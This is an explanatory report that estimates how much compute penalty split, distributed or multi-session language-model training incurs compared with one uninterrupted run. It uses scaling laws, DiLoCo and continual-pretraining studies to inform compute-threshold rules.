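# Split versus single-run AI training at equal total compute

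## What does it mean for split training to equal one large run?

Training sets an AI model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over data. This arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Developers of large language models usually aim to use their FLOP in a single run, which trains one model without interruption on one tightly connected cluster of chips. They can also use the same total in a split effort, which divides the training by time, place or data, or among several models.

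Some laws and treaty proposals forbid, license or monitor training above a set number of FLOP. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such rules use compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. If split training produces as capable a model as a single run with the same total compute, a rule applied to each part separately will miss it. But if splitting wastes most of the compute, the rule remains nearly as effective.

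### A training step

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces of roughly four characters of English, and learns to predict each token from those before it. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of this training. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the tokens that actually followed. In the backward pass, the computer works from the output back towards the input to calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The computer adds up the gradients from the whole batch. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

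Avesani and colleagues put the usual batch size at one to ten million tokens per step, and calculate that one batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. A run repeats the step many thousands of times, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Training is therefore hard to divide, because chips can share the work within a step but cannot start the next step until the current one is finished.

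The most common optimisers, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use them to smooth the direction of the update and set its size. These averages make up the optimiser's state. They take up eight of the 18 bytes per parameter that Narayanan counts in slides on parallel model training. The other ten are two for the working copy of the weight, four for its gradient and four for a more precise copy of the weight. For Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, all 18 bytes come to 6,120 gigabytes. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, may contain all of this or only the weights. An optimiser that restarts from the weights alone has to build up its averages again.

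The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step, and developers vary it over the run according to a schedule. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used a typical schedule, in which the rate rose during the first 1,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to 5% of its peak at the end of training. High rates make fast progress but keep the weights fluctuating, and the low rates at the end let them settle. To set such a schedule, the developer has to know in advance when the run will finish. A developer who plans to stop partway and continue later has to decide whether to lower the rate before stopping. Lowering it gives a better model now, but training then has to resume at a low rate or raise it again.

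### Counting the compute

Developers and regulators estimate the total with a short formula that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives the factor of six. The forward pass takes two FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, adding four, because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

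The formula is an approximation that leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of text the model handles at once. As a rule of thumb, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats the omission as harmless when the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token, exceeds one twelfth of the text length in tokens. Researchers also differ over whether to count the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into those numbers. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the two best-known studies of how loss depends on compute made opposite choices. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, offers the same formula to companies that must estimate their own training compute, and accepts an error margin of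 30%. A difference between two training methods equivalent to less than 30% of the compute would therefore fall within the reporting error.

The formula does not include the number of machines, sites or sessions. For a model of a given size, training on a trillion tokens takes the same FLOP whether it happens in one run, in ten successive sessions of 100 billion tokens, or at ten sites with 100 billion each. The formula also does not measure how good the model is. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and one with 2.6 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens took about 1.5 × 10²³, though nobody would expect the two to behave alike. For any given total, some combination of model size and data, called compute-optimal, gives the lowest loss. A fair test of splitting has to keep the combination fixed, or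 it will also measure the effect of a badly chosen model size. Charles and colleagues give both of the methods they compare the same model size and number of tokens.

### Why large runs sit in one cluster

A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. Avesani and colleagues measured about 105,000 tokens per second when they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on one graphics processor. They estimate that a model ten times larger would need more than three years to train on a trillion tokens on the same chip. Memory is an even tighter limit. Narayanan counts 6,120 gigabytes for Nemotron-4, enough to fill more than 75 chips with 80 gigabytes each before any text is processed. So developers spread a run over thousands of chips, which have to communicate with each other.

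In data-parallel training, the standard arrangement, many copies of the model process different parts of the batch at the same time. At the end of every step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights stay identical. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a 524,288-token batch. One processor can work through it in sixteen portions, adding up the gradients as it goes, or eight processors can take two portions each and then combine their gradients. The optimiser receives the same total either way and produces the same weights, apart from rounding. Data-parallel training on thousands of chips therefore still counts as a single run.

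The exchange is large because the gradient contains one number for every parameter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Each data-parallel worker has to send about 812 gigabytes and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds. That is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, the capacity of roughly a thousand gigabit internet lines. *How To Scale Your Model* explains that adding chips shortens the calculation, since each chip handles fewer tokens, but does not reduce the volume of gradients, so past some point the chips mostly wait for the network. Larger batches would give the chips more to do between exchanges, but with diminishing returns for training.

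Training a model that does not fit on one chip requires a second kind of traffic between chips. Developers may place different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or split the calculations inside each layer across chips (tensor parallelism). Tensor parallelism typically requires four exchanges per layer for every portion of text, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the chips can do little until each exchange is complete. This favours short cables and specialised switches. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) says that standard practice requires large clusters of tightly co-located chips.

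The single run is best understood as an idealised standard of comparison, because real runs fit the description only loosely. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google used several data centres for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. If sites exchange complete gradients at every step, the arithmetic is the same as in one building, however far apart they are. Distance affects the model only if it slows the exchange so much that the developer chooses to combine the copies less often. Real runs are also interrupted. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) reports that Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and that network switches and cables caused 35 of them.

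Kryś and colleagues also distinguish "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from "decentralised" training, in which a community contributes the machines and nobody has central control. The two differ in who runs the machines, but the same mathematics can apply to both.

### Ways of dividing the work

The simplest way to split training is over time. A developer trains a model for a while, saves a checkpoint, and continues training it on the same kind of data days or months later, perhaps on other machines. If the checkpoint preserves the weights, the optimiser's state, and the position in the schedule and the data, the first step of the new session is the one the uninterrupted run would have taken. The split run may differ from the single run if some of this information is missing, or if the earlier session has already lowered the learning rate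 to its final value.

Stages can also differ from one another. In continual pretraining, the developer gives an already trained model further general training, usually on new data. The developer can also change the model itself, for example by adding layers to a small model and training the larger one from there. Mild changes between stages are routine. Avesani and colleagues mention that developers may lengthen the text sequences in later stages so the model can handle longer documents. Unlike a plain pause, more drastic changes raise the concern that new data may displace what the model learned from the old, or that compute spent on the small model may improve the large one less than training it directly would.

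Parallel splits divide the work among replicas, which are copies of the model that train at the same time, usually one per site. These splits differ mainly in how often the developer combines the replicas, which ranges from every step, as in data-parallel training, to never.

The basic form of low-communication training is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the plain version of the training step. Each replica trains alone for a number of steps, called the synchronisation interval, and then all the replicas average their weights. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) presents this as an alternative to the earlier way of saving communication, which was to enlarge the batch. Performance tends to suffer when batches grow too big, so local SGD leaves the batch size unchanged and makes the exchanges less frequent. The interval can also vary. In *Communication-efficient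 SGD*, Spiridonoff (2021) proposes having the replicas communicate less and less often as training proceeds.

The best-known version for language models is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every replica starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own portion of the data, for 30 steps in most of the experiments by Charles and colleagues. The sites then average the replicas' total weight changes. A second, "outer" optimiser treats this average as a gradient and updates the shared weights, from which every replica starts again. Other low-communication methods keep the frequent exchanges but compress what the replicas send.

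If the interval covers the whole of training, the replicas are averaged only once, at the end. *Communication trade-offs for synchronized distributed SGD with large step size* (2019) presents this "one-shot averaging" and averaging at every step as the two extremes of one family, with local SGD in between. Developers of language models know one-shot averaging as merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models into one. Horoi and colleagues show that a round of DiLoCo with a plain outer optimiser has the same mathematical form as a common kind of merge. Unlike ordinary merging, DiLoCo repeats the cycle of training and merging many times.

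The parallel is imperfect, as they acknowledge. DiLoCo's replicas train on the same objective, using portions of one dataset, while the models in a typical merge share a starting checkpoint but have since specialised on different data or tasks. A merging experiment may therefore mix the effects of combining models infrequently with the effects of training them on different data.

In the most separate form of split training, the developer never combines the models' weights. An ensemble runs every query through each model and averages their predictions. Alternatively, each model can handle the tasks it is best at. If ten models split a fixed compute budget equally, each is trained with a tenth of it, and any advantage over one such model has to come from using them together.

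### Three meanings of "equal"

In the strictest sense, split training equals a single run if it produces the same weights. Data-parallel training meets this standard because all replicas calculate their gradients from the same weights, which is equivalent to one machine processing a larger batch. Resuming from a complete checkpoint also meets it. Local SGD generally does not, because from the second step of an interval onwards each replica calculates gradients from its own weights. Charles and colleagues write that DiLoCo "fundamentally alters training dynamics", and note that its outer optimiser makes it differ from data-parallel training even with a single replica. Failing to meet this standard matters little, because two single runs that start from different random weights also end with different ones, and a developer would normally be content with either.

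A more useful test is whether both approaches reach the same evaluation loss, the average prediction error on text held out of training. Evaluation loss registers small differences, and researchers can use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to compute, to convert a gap into a compute penalty. This penalty is the factor by which the split effort's compute exceeds what a single run would need for the same loss. But the fairness of the comparison depends on the set-up. A learning rate that suits data-parallel training may not suit replicas that rarely synchronize, so if a study tunes one method and neglects the other, its result will reflect the difference in tuning. Charles and colleagues searched for good learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method, on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, and for DiLoCo they tested the shared model instead of any one replica.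 The choice of held-out text also matters. Theirs came from C4, the collection of web text that supplied the training data for most of their experiments. That is a natural choice when the training data stay the same, but after a change of data a model can have a lower loss on one kind of text and a higher loss on another.

The third meaning is equal capability in use, where the models answer questions, write programs or carry out tasks equally well. Researchers have to measure this separately from loss, which is an average over every token in the held-out text. Most of those tokens have little to do with any particular skill, so two models with the same loss can still differ at arithmetic or programming. Charles and colleagues gave their models three standard multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science (HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy), without any further training on the tasks.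 Test scores are closer to what people want from a model, but a short test can miss a difference that would show up in the loss. For ensembles and groups of specialised models, capability in use is also the fairest basis for comparison, since there is no single set of weights to examine. This is the kind of equality that ultimately matters for a compute threshold, and comparing losses gives only indirect evidence of it.

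## How is a gap in loss turned into a gap in compute?

Comparisons of split and single-run training usually find a small difference in evaluation loss, such as 1%. That difference could mean the split effort wasted a little of its compute or most of it, depending on how fast a single run's loss falls as its compute grows. If a split effort uses 10²² FLOP and reaches a loss that a single run would reach with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, its compute penalty is 2.

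### The scaling law

Researchers most often describe the fall in loss with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as it trains on more data. E stays the same regardless of the size of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this irreducible loss, or floor, as the entropy of natural text. Several words could often come next, and even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which one will.

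With compute fixed at about 6ND, a developer can enlarge the model only by training it on fewer tokens. At the best balance between the two, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute C. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the exponent:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The formula is widely used, but its constants are uncertain. The original fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which makes γ about 0.155. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph and repeated the fit. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which raises γ to about 0.178. The original team confirmed that the results differed because their program had averaged the errors over all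 runs instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers made it stop searching too early.

The correction did not change the practical advice. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods. The new constants imply about 20, the ratio the team had used for its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the guidance robust.

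Charles and colleagues used a simpler formula for their data-parallel baseline. They fixed the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and fitted loss L to model size N alone, which gave L ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953). Tokens grow in proportion to N, so compute C grows as N² and loss falls roughly as C^(−0.048). This power law has no floor, so it would eventually predict a loss near zero, which is impossible for real text. It may still fit well over a limited range.

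### From loss to compute

The conversions below are this report's own calculations from the published fits. Under the power law, the compute penalty is the ratio of the two losses raised to the power 1/0.04765, or about 21. A loss 1% higher therefore means a compute penalty of 1.01²¹, or about 1.23 times, and a loss 5% higher means a penalty of 2.8 times. Small gaps in loss correspond to large gaps in compute because doubling the compute lowers loss by only about 3%.

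With a floor, the same calculation uses only the part of the loss above E:

penalty = [(L_split − E) / (L_single − E)]^(1/γ)

If the single run reaches a loss of 2.4, then 0.71 of that lies above the floor under the original constants. A 1% gap adds 0.024, which is 3.4% of the loss above the floor, so the penalty is 1.24, almost the same as before. At a loss of 2.0, only 0.31 lies above the floor, so a 1% gap adds 6.5% to it and the penalty rises to 1.50. The re-estimated floor is higher, which raises the penalty to 1.79. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, the main training text of Charles and colleagues, and found a floor of about 1.87 with both exponents at 0.353, which gives a penalty of 2.24 at the same loss.

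| Fit | Floor | 1% gap at loss 2.4 | 1% gap at loss 2.0 | 5% gap at loss 2.4 | 5% gap at loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, power law | none | 1.23 | 1.23 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 1.29 | 2.24 | 3.2 | 25 |

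The formulas nearly agree at a loss of 2.4 but differ widely at 2.0, so it matters which one better describes the larger models. Measurements by Charles and colleagues offer some evidence. Their power law predicts losses of 2.31, 2.20 and 2.02 for models with 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, and the data-parallel runs reached 2.326, 2.224 and 2.090. The excess over the predicted loss grows from about 0.5% to 3.5%, as it would if loss had a floor. Poor settings could also explain the growth, because the team tuned the models up to 2.4 billion parameters by trial but used predicted settings for the two largest.

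One can also read the slope from neighbouring runs instead of using the formulas. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, compute rose 6.25-fold and the loss fell by 6%. At that rate, closing a 1% gap takes about 1.34 times the compute, compared with 1.25 times between 2.4 and 4 billion. So 1.23 is reasonable for models of up to a few billion parameters and somewhat low at ten billion. It is probably far too low for much larger models.

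Because of the floor, a split effort with a constant penalty shows a smaller percentage gap as loss falls. With the original constants, a penalty of 1.24 would produce a gap of 1% at a loss of 2.4 but only about 0.5% at a loss of 2.0. A percentage gap that shrinks as models grow is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, and a constant gap means the penalty is rising.

### What can distort the comparison

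If poor tuning leaves the single run's loss 1% too high, the comparison hides a penalty of about 1.23. Lourie and colleagues tested how the amount of tuning affects scaling laws fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They varied how many combinations of settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each size. They saw no law with four combinations, and the results with 16 were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared with 64, but they needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A comparison on tiny models with only a few combinations of settings is therefore weak evidence, whichever method wins.

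Comparing both methods at the same large batch size also handicaps the single data-parallel run. Charles and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the batch size made data-parallel training much worse but hardly affected DiLoCo with a single replica.

The learning-rate schedule can distort the result too. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, model the loss at any step s of a run as

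L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to that step, and S₂ measures how far the rate has already come down, with a short delay before the loss responds. (C is a fitted constant here, not compute.) They fitted the formula to 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, and it predicted the loss curves of other schedules over 60,000 steps with an average error of about 0.2%. Partway through the single run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than that of a run planned to finish there. Counting the compute used when the single run's training curve passed the split effort's final loss would therefore make the single run look slower than it is and the penalty for splitting too small. Hoffmann and colleagues say that using losses from partway through a schedule caused part of the error in earlier advice to put most extra compute into bigger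 models.

Constants fitted in one study may not suit another, even on the same data. The C4 fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* predicts a loss of 2.18 for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, about 4% above what Charles and colleagues measured on C4. The two studies may have used different tokenizers, which would change the loss per token, or different model designs. Many reported gaps between split and single-run training are smaller than 4%, so a study's own baseline runs are a better source for the slope than a published formula.

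Extrapolation is the hardest problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Hoffmann formula to four published sets of training runs with a standard procedure. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most and least optimistic fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better software for fitting would remove some of this spread, since the standard procedure had missed the best fit by 2% to 180% of its fitting error. Some would remain, because on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in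 compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew.

The largest run by Charles and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 525 times as much. Within the range of the baseline runs, converting a loss gap into a compute gap only requires interpolating between measured losses, so the ambiguity matters little. A penalty quoted for the largest current models based on experiments of this size is a guess about both the loss gap and the slope of the loss curve at that scale.

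### Models too small for their compute

A split effort may also end up with a model of the wrong size, for example if each part can only handle a small one. To measure the effect of size, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, adjusting the number of tokens to stay within each budget. At each budget, loss was lowest at one size and rose for smaller and larger models. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla was clearly better, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

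Gopher was too large for its compute, but a model can also be too small. With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a best size of about 96 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.96. A model one tenth that size, trained on ten times the tokens, uses the same compute and reaches a loss of 2.01. That loss is only 2.6% higher, but a well-sized model would need just 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to match it, so the compute penalty is a factor of about 5.4. The original constants give 4.9. At half the best size, the penalty is only about 1.2, and developers often accept it because a smaller model costs less to run.

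The larger figure is rough. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on two large grids of training runs and found errors of several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. Errors of that size could obscure a 2.6% gap. The paper attributes them to the formula adding the effects of size and data, when growing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

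### Parts that are never combined

Suppose a developer divides a compute budget into k equal parts, trains a separate model with each, and never combines the models. Each model matches a single run with 1/k of the total compute, so using only the best one gives a compute penalty of k, apart from small differences in luck. Under the power law from Charles and colleagues, the loss would be about 12% higher than that of one large run for ten parts, and about 3% higher for two.

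The performance of one of the k models is a lower bound on what a split effort can achieve, because the developer can always discard the other k − 1. Any method of combining the parts, including the ensembles discussed later, is worth using only if it beats this bound. If a parallel method with ten sites had a penalty above 10, the developer would do better to train at one site and leave the rest idle.

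The bound assumes that each part trains a model suited to its smaller budget. If each of ten parts instead trains a full-size model on a tenth of the data, the model is too large for its compute. With the re-estimated constants, its loss is then only as low as that of a suitably sized model trained with about a sixteenth of the total compute.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Loss is only indirect evidence of capability. Its reliability depends on whether the aim is to forecast a benchmark score or to compare two models with the same loss.

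Forecasts of task performance from loss are unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, although both had trained models on C4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises predictably with training compute. The two findings are compatible, since a few popular benchmarks can be predictable even if most tasks in a broader collection are not.

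Comparing models with equal loss is easier because it requires no forecast. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work on small models relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokeniser. This supports using loss to compare a single run with a split effort on the same data, although the list does not include how developers divided the training.

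The support disappears when the data differ. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Which collection appeared better at a given loss depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on code. If the stages or parts of a split effort use different data, a penalty calculated from a single held-out text could therefore have the wrong sign, and the comparison has to rely more on benchmark results.

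## Does training in successive sessions cost anything?

Pausing does not by itself make training worse. A run that resumes from a complete checkpoint takes the same next step it would have taken without the pause, except for possible rounding differences. Chips round the result of every addition, so if the new session spreads the batch over a different number of chips, they add the gradients in a different order and get slightly different last digits.

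Large runs depend on resuming from checkpoints. Llama 3 405B trained for only about three hours on average between interruptions, and it still counts as one run. If every checkpoint is complete, the compute penalty is 1 (no extra compute), regardless of the number of sessions or the length of the pauses. The penalty rises above 1 when a checkpoint is incomplete, or when the developer has already lowered the learning rate to finish the earlier session.

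### What an incomplete checkpoint loses

Published models often come without the optimiser's state, so Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, reset the optimiser at the start of every new session. This discards little information. With the AdamW settings that Tissue and colleagues used, the running averages reach back only about 10 steps for the gradients and 20 for their squares, so the optimiser rebuilds them almost at once. When Ibrahim and colleagues started a session at the full learning rate with a fresh optimiser and new data, the training loss spiked briefly. Raising the rate gradually over the first 0.5% to 2% of the session prevented the spike, and after 50 billion tokens all the variants had similar losses. None of their runs kept the old state, so every gap they report includes the effect of the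 reset, which they did not measure separately.

Without a record of the previous session's position in the data, a new session may repeat text the model has already seen. Repeating text once also seems to do little harm. In one of the runs described below, half of the second session's 300 billion tokens came from the first session's data, and the final average loss matched that of a single run without repeats.

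The learning-rate schedule matters far more. A developer can easily record where the old schedule ended, but that is a poor point to resume from if the learning rate was already low.

### Why a finished model is hard to continue

Developers usually lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak or less by the end of a run. If they later continue at that low rate, the model learns slowly. If they raise it again, which researchers call re-warming, the loss goes up before it comes down. The annealing law from Tissue and colleagues, L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂, gives an estimate of what each choice costs. They call S₁, the sum of the learning rates, the forward area. It roughly measures how far the optimiser has moved the weights in total. S₂, the annealing area, adds up the reductions in the rate:

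S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × λ^(i−k), with k ≤ i ≤ s

Here η is the learning rate at each step, and λ, which they set to 0.999, spreads the effect of each reduction over roughly the next thousand steps. Re-warming adds negative terms, so S₂ shrinks and the loss rises. S₂ recovers when the developer lowers the rate again at the end of the new session, and the forward area from the earlier session is kept throughout.

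From this, Tissue and colleagues predict that re-warming to a higher peak causes a larger jump in loss followed by a faster fall, and that the number of steps spent raising the learning rate hardly affects the final loss. Both predictions match earlier experiments. They also tested the law on a schedule that raised and lowered the rate several times, using constants fitted to runs that never raised it after the start. The predicted loss curve closely matched the measured one.

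Their fit for a 594-million-parameter model has L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.55 and C = 0.411, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. These constants give an estimate of how much the final loss rises when a run of 60,000 steps is split into two equal sessions on the same kind of data. The table compares each way of splitting with a single run on the matching schedule, leaving out the few hundred warm-up steps.

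| Learning rate in the two sessions | Predicted gap in loss | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each session follows a cosine curve from the peak to zero | about 0.01% | about 1.0 |
| Each session holds the peak rate, then lowers it to zero over its last 6,000 steps | 0.1% | 1.05 |
| The first session follows a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak, and the second stays there | 1.9% | 1.7 |

Two cosine sessions lose almost nothing because together they cover the same forward area as one long cosine run. In the middle row, the extra period of falling rates loses forward area worth 3,000 steps at the full rate. However many sessions there are, the penalty under this law cannot exceed about 1.11 if each session lasts many thousands of steps and spends its last fifth lowering the rate to zero. Leaving the rate low loses much more, because the 30,000 steps of the second session then add only as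 much forward area as 3,000 steps at the peak rate.

Measurements support the large penalty for keeping the learning rate low. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in two stages. In some runs they lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak during the first stage and to zero during the second, without re-warming. In others they held it at the peak until the second stage and lowered it then. Lowering it early left the final loss 0.047 to 0.059 higher for the smaller model and 0.081 to 0.084 higher for the larger one. The data changed between stages, but in the same way in every run, so the schedule accounts for the gap. At a loss of 2.4, for example, these gaps would correspond to penalties of 1.5 to 1.7 for the smaller model and about 2 for the larger one under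 the power law from Charles and colleagues.

### How close do re-warmed models come?

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied re-warming. They took Pythia 410M, an open model trained on 300 billion tokens of a mixed English collection called the Pile, and continued training it on SlimPajama, a newer collection of 297 billion tokens from similar sources. They raised the learning rate to half, equal to or twice its original peak, then lowered it to a tenth of the new peak. Higher peaks gave a lower loss on SlimPajama and a higher loss on the Pile. All the re-warmed models did better on SlimPajama than a new model trained on SlimPajama alone. But the re-warmed models had used more than twice as much compute in total, so this comparison doesn't show whether split training matches a single run at equal compute.

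They also re-warmed the model while continuing on the Pile itself, to find out whether the change of data had caused the initial rise in loss. The loss still rose, and had not returned to its starting level after 50 billion tokens. The annealing law predicts a full recovery, but the test may have been too short to show one. In the main experiment, the learning rate reached its lowest value only after 240 billion tokens. If the Pile test followed the same schedule, the rate was still at about nine tenths of its peak when the test ended, and the law also predicts a raised loss at that point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that re-warming raises the loss for a while, but only weak evidence that the damage lasts.

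Ibrahim and colleagues compared split training with single-run training. They trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then raised the learning rate again and continued on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes from scratch on all 600 billion tokens mixed together. They repeated the test at the smaller size with 200 billion tokens of German web text as the second dataset.

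Their main remedy for forgetting was replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new session. They removed an equal amount of new data each time, so replay added no compute.

| Model and second dataset | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the second dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, SlimPajama | two sessions, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | two sessions, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
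| | two sessions, 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.35 |
| | one run | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | two sessions, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | two sessions, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | one run | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion, SlimPajama | two sessions, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | two sessions, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | one run | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

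Without replay of the old text, the second session improved the model on new text but undid much of what it had learned about the old. Small amounts of replay helped a great deal. When the old text was the Pile and the new text was SlimPajama, 1% replay lowered the smaller model's loss on the Pile from 2.44 to 2.26.

Ibrahim and colleagues present their method as matching full retraining with a fraction of the compute. This is true for a developer who already has the first model, because updating it takes 300 billion more tokens, while starting again takes 600 billion. But the saving leaves out the compute spent on the first model. When that is included, both routes used 600 billion tokens and the same FLOP, apart from small differences in how each study would count them. Splitting the training therefore saved no compute in total, and the remaining question is how much performance it lost.

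With 5% replay, the loss was 0.02 worse at both sizes. Under the power law from Charles and colleagues, that gap corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.2 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger. The Hoffmann formula, with model size held fixed, gives 1.4 to 1.6, because at 600 billion tokens additional text lowers the loss only slowly. All these figures are rough, because the losses are reported to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03, and because they average over two collections, which a particular developer might weight differently. With 50% replay, the smaller model had no measurable gap, so the break between sessions probably didn't cause the 0.02. A better explanation is the order in which the model was trained on the two datasets, and a developer who stays with one kind of data can avoid that problem.

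Benchmark results are consistent with this but add little precision. On English tests, the smaller model averaged 35.1% after two sessions with 5% replay and 34.3% after one run, a difference that Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to noise.

### Schedules that leave the run open

A developer who expects to continue can avoid re-warming by not lowering the learning rate until the end. The usual method is a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls during a short final phase, often called the cooldown. The developer saves a checkpoint before the cooldown and starts the next session from there. Because the training setup hasn't changed, this is the exact resumption described at the beginning.

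The single run loses nothing by using such a schedule, which matched or beat the cosine schedule in experiments by Tissue and colleagues. According to their law, holding the learning rate high adds a good deal of forward area and only slightly reduces the annealing area, and the best cooldown takes up around 10% to 20% of the run. They confirm the finding of Hägele and colleagues (2024) that cooldowns can be too short or too long, but dispute that paper's claim that one shape of cooldown is best at every length.

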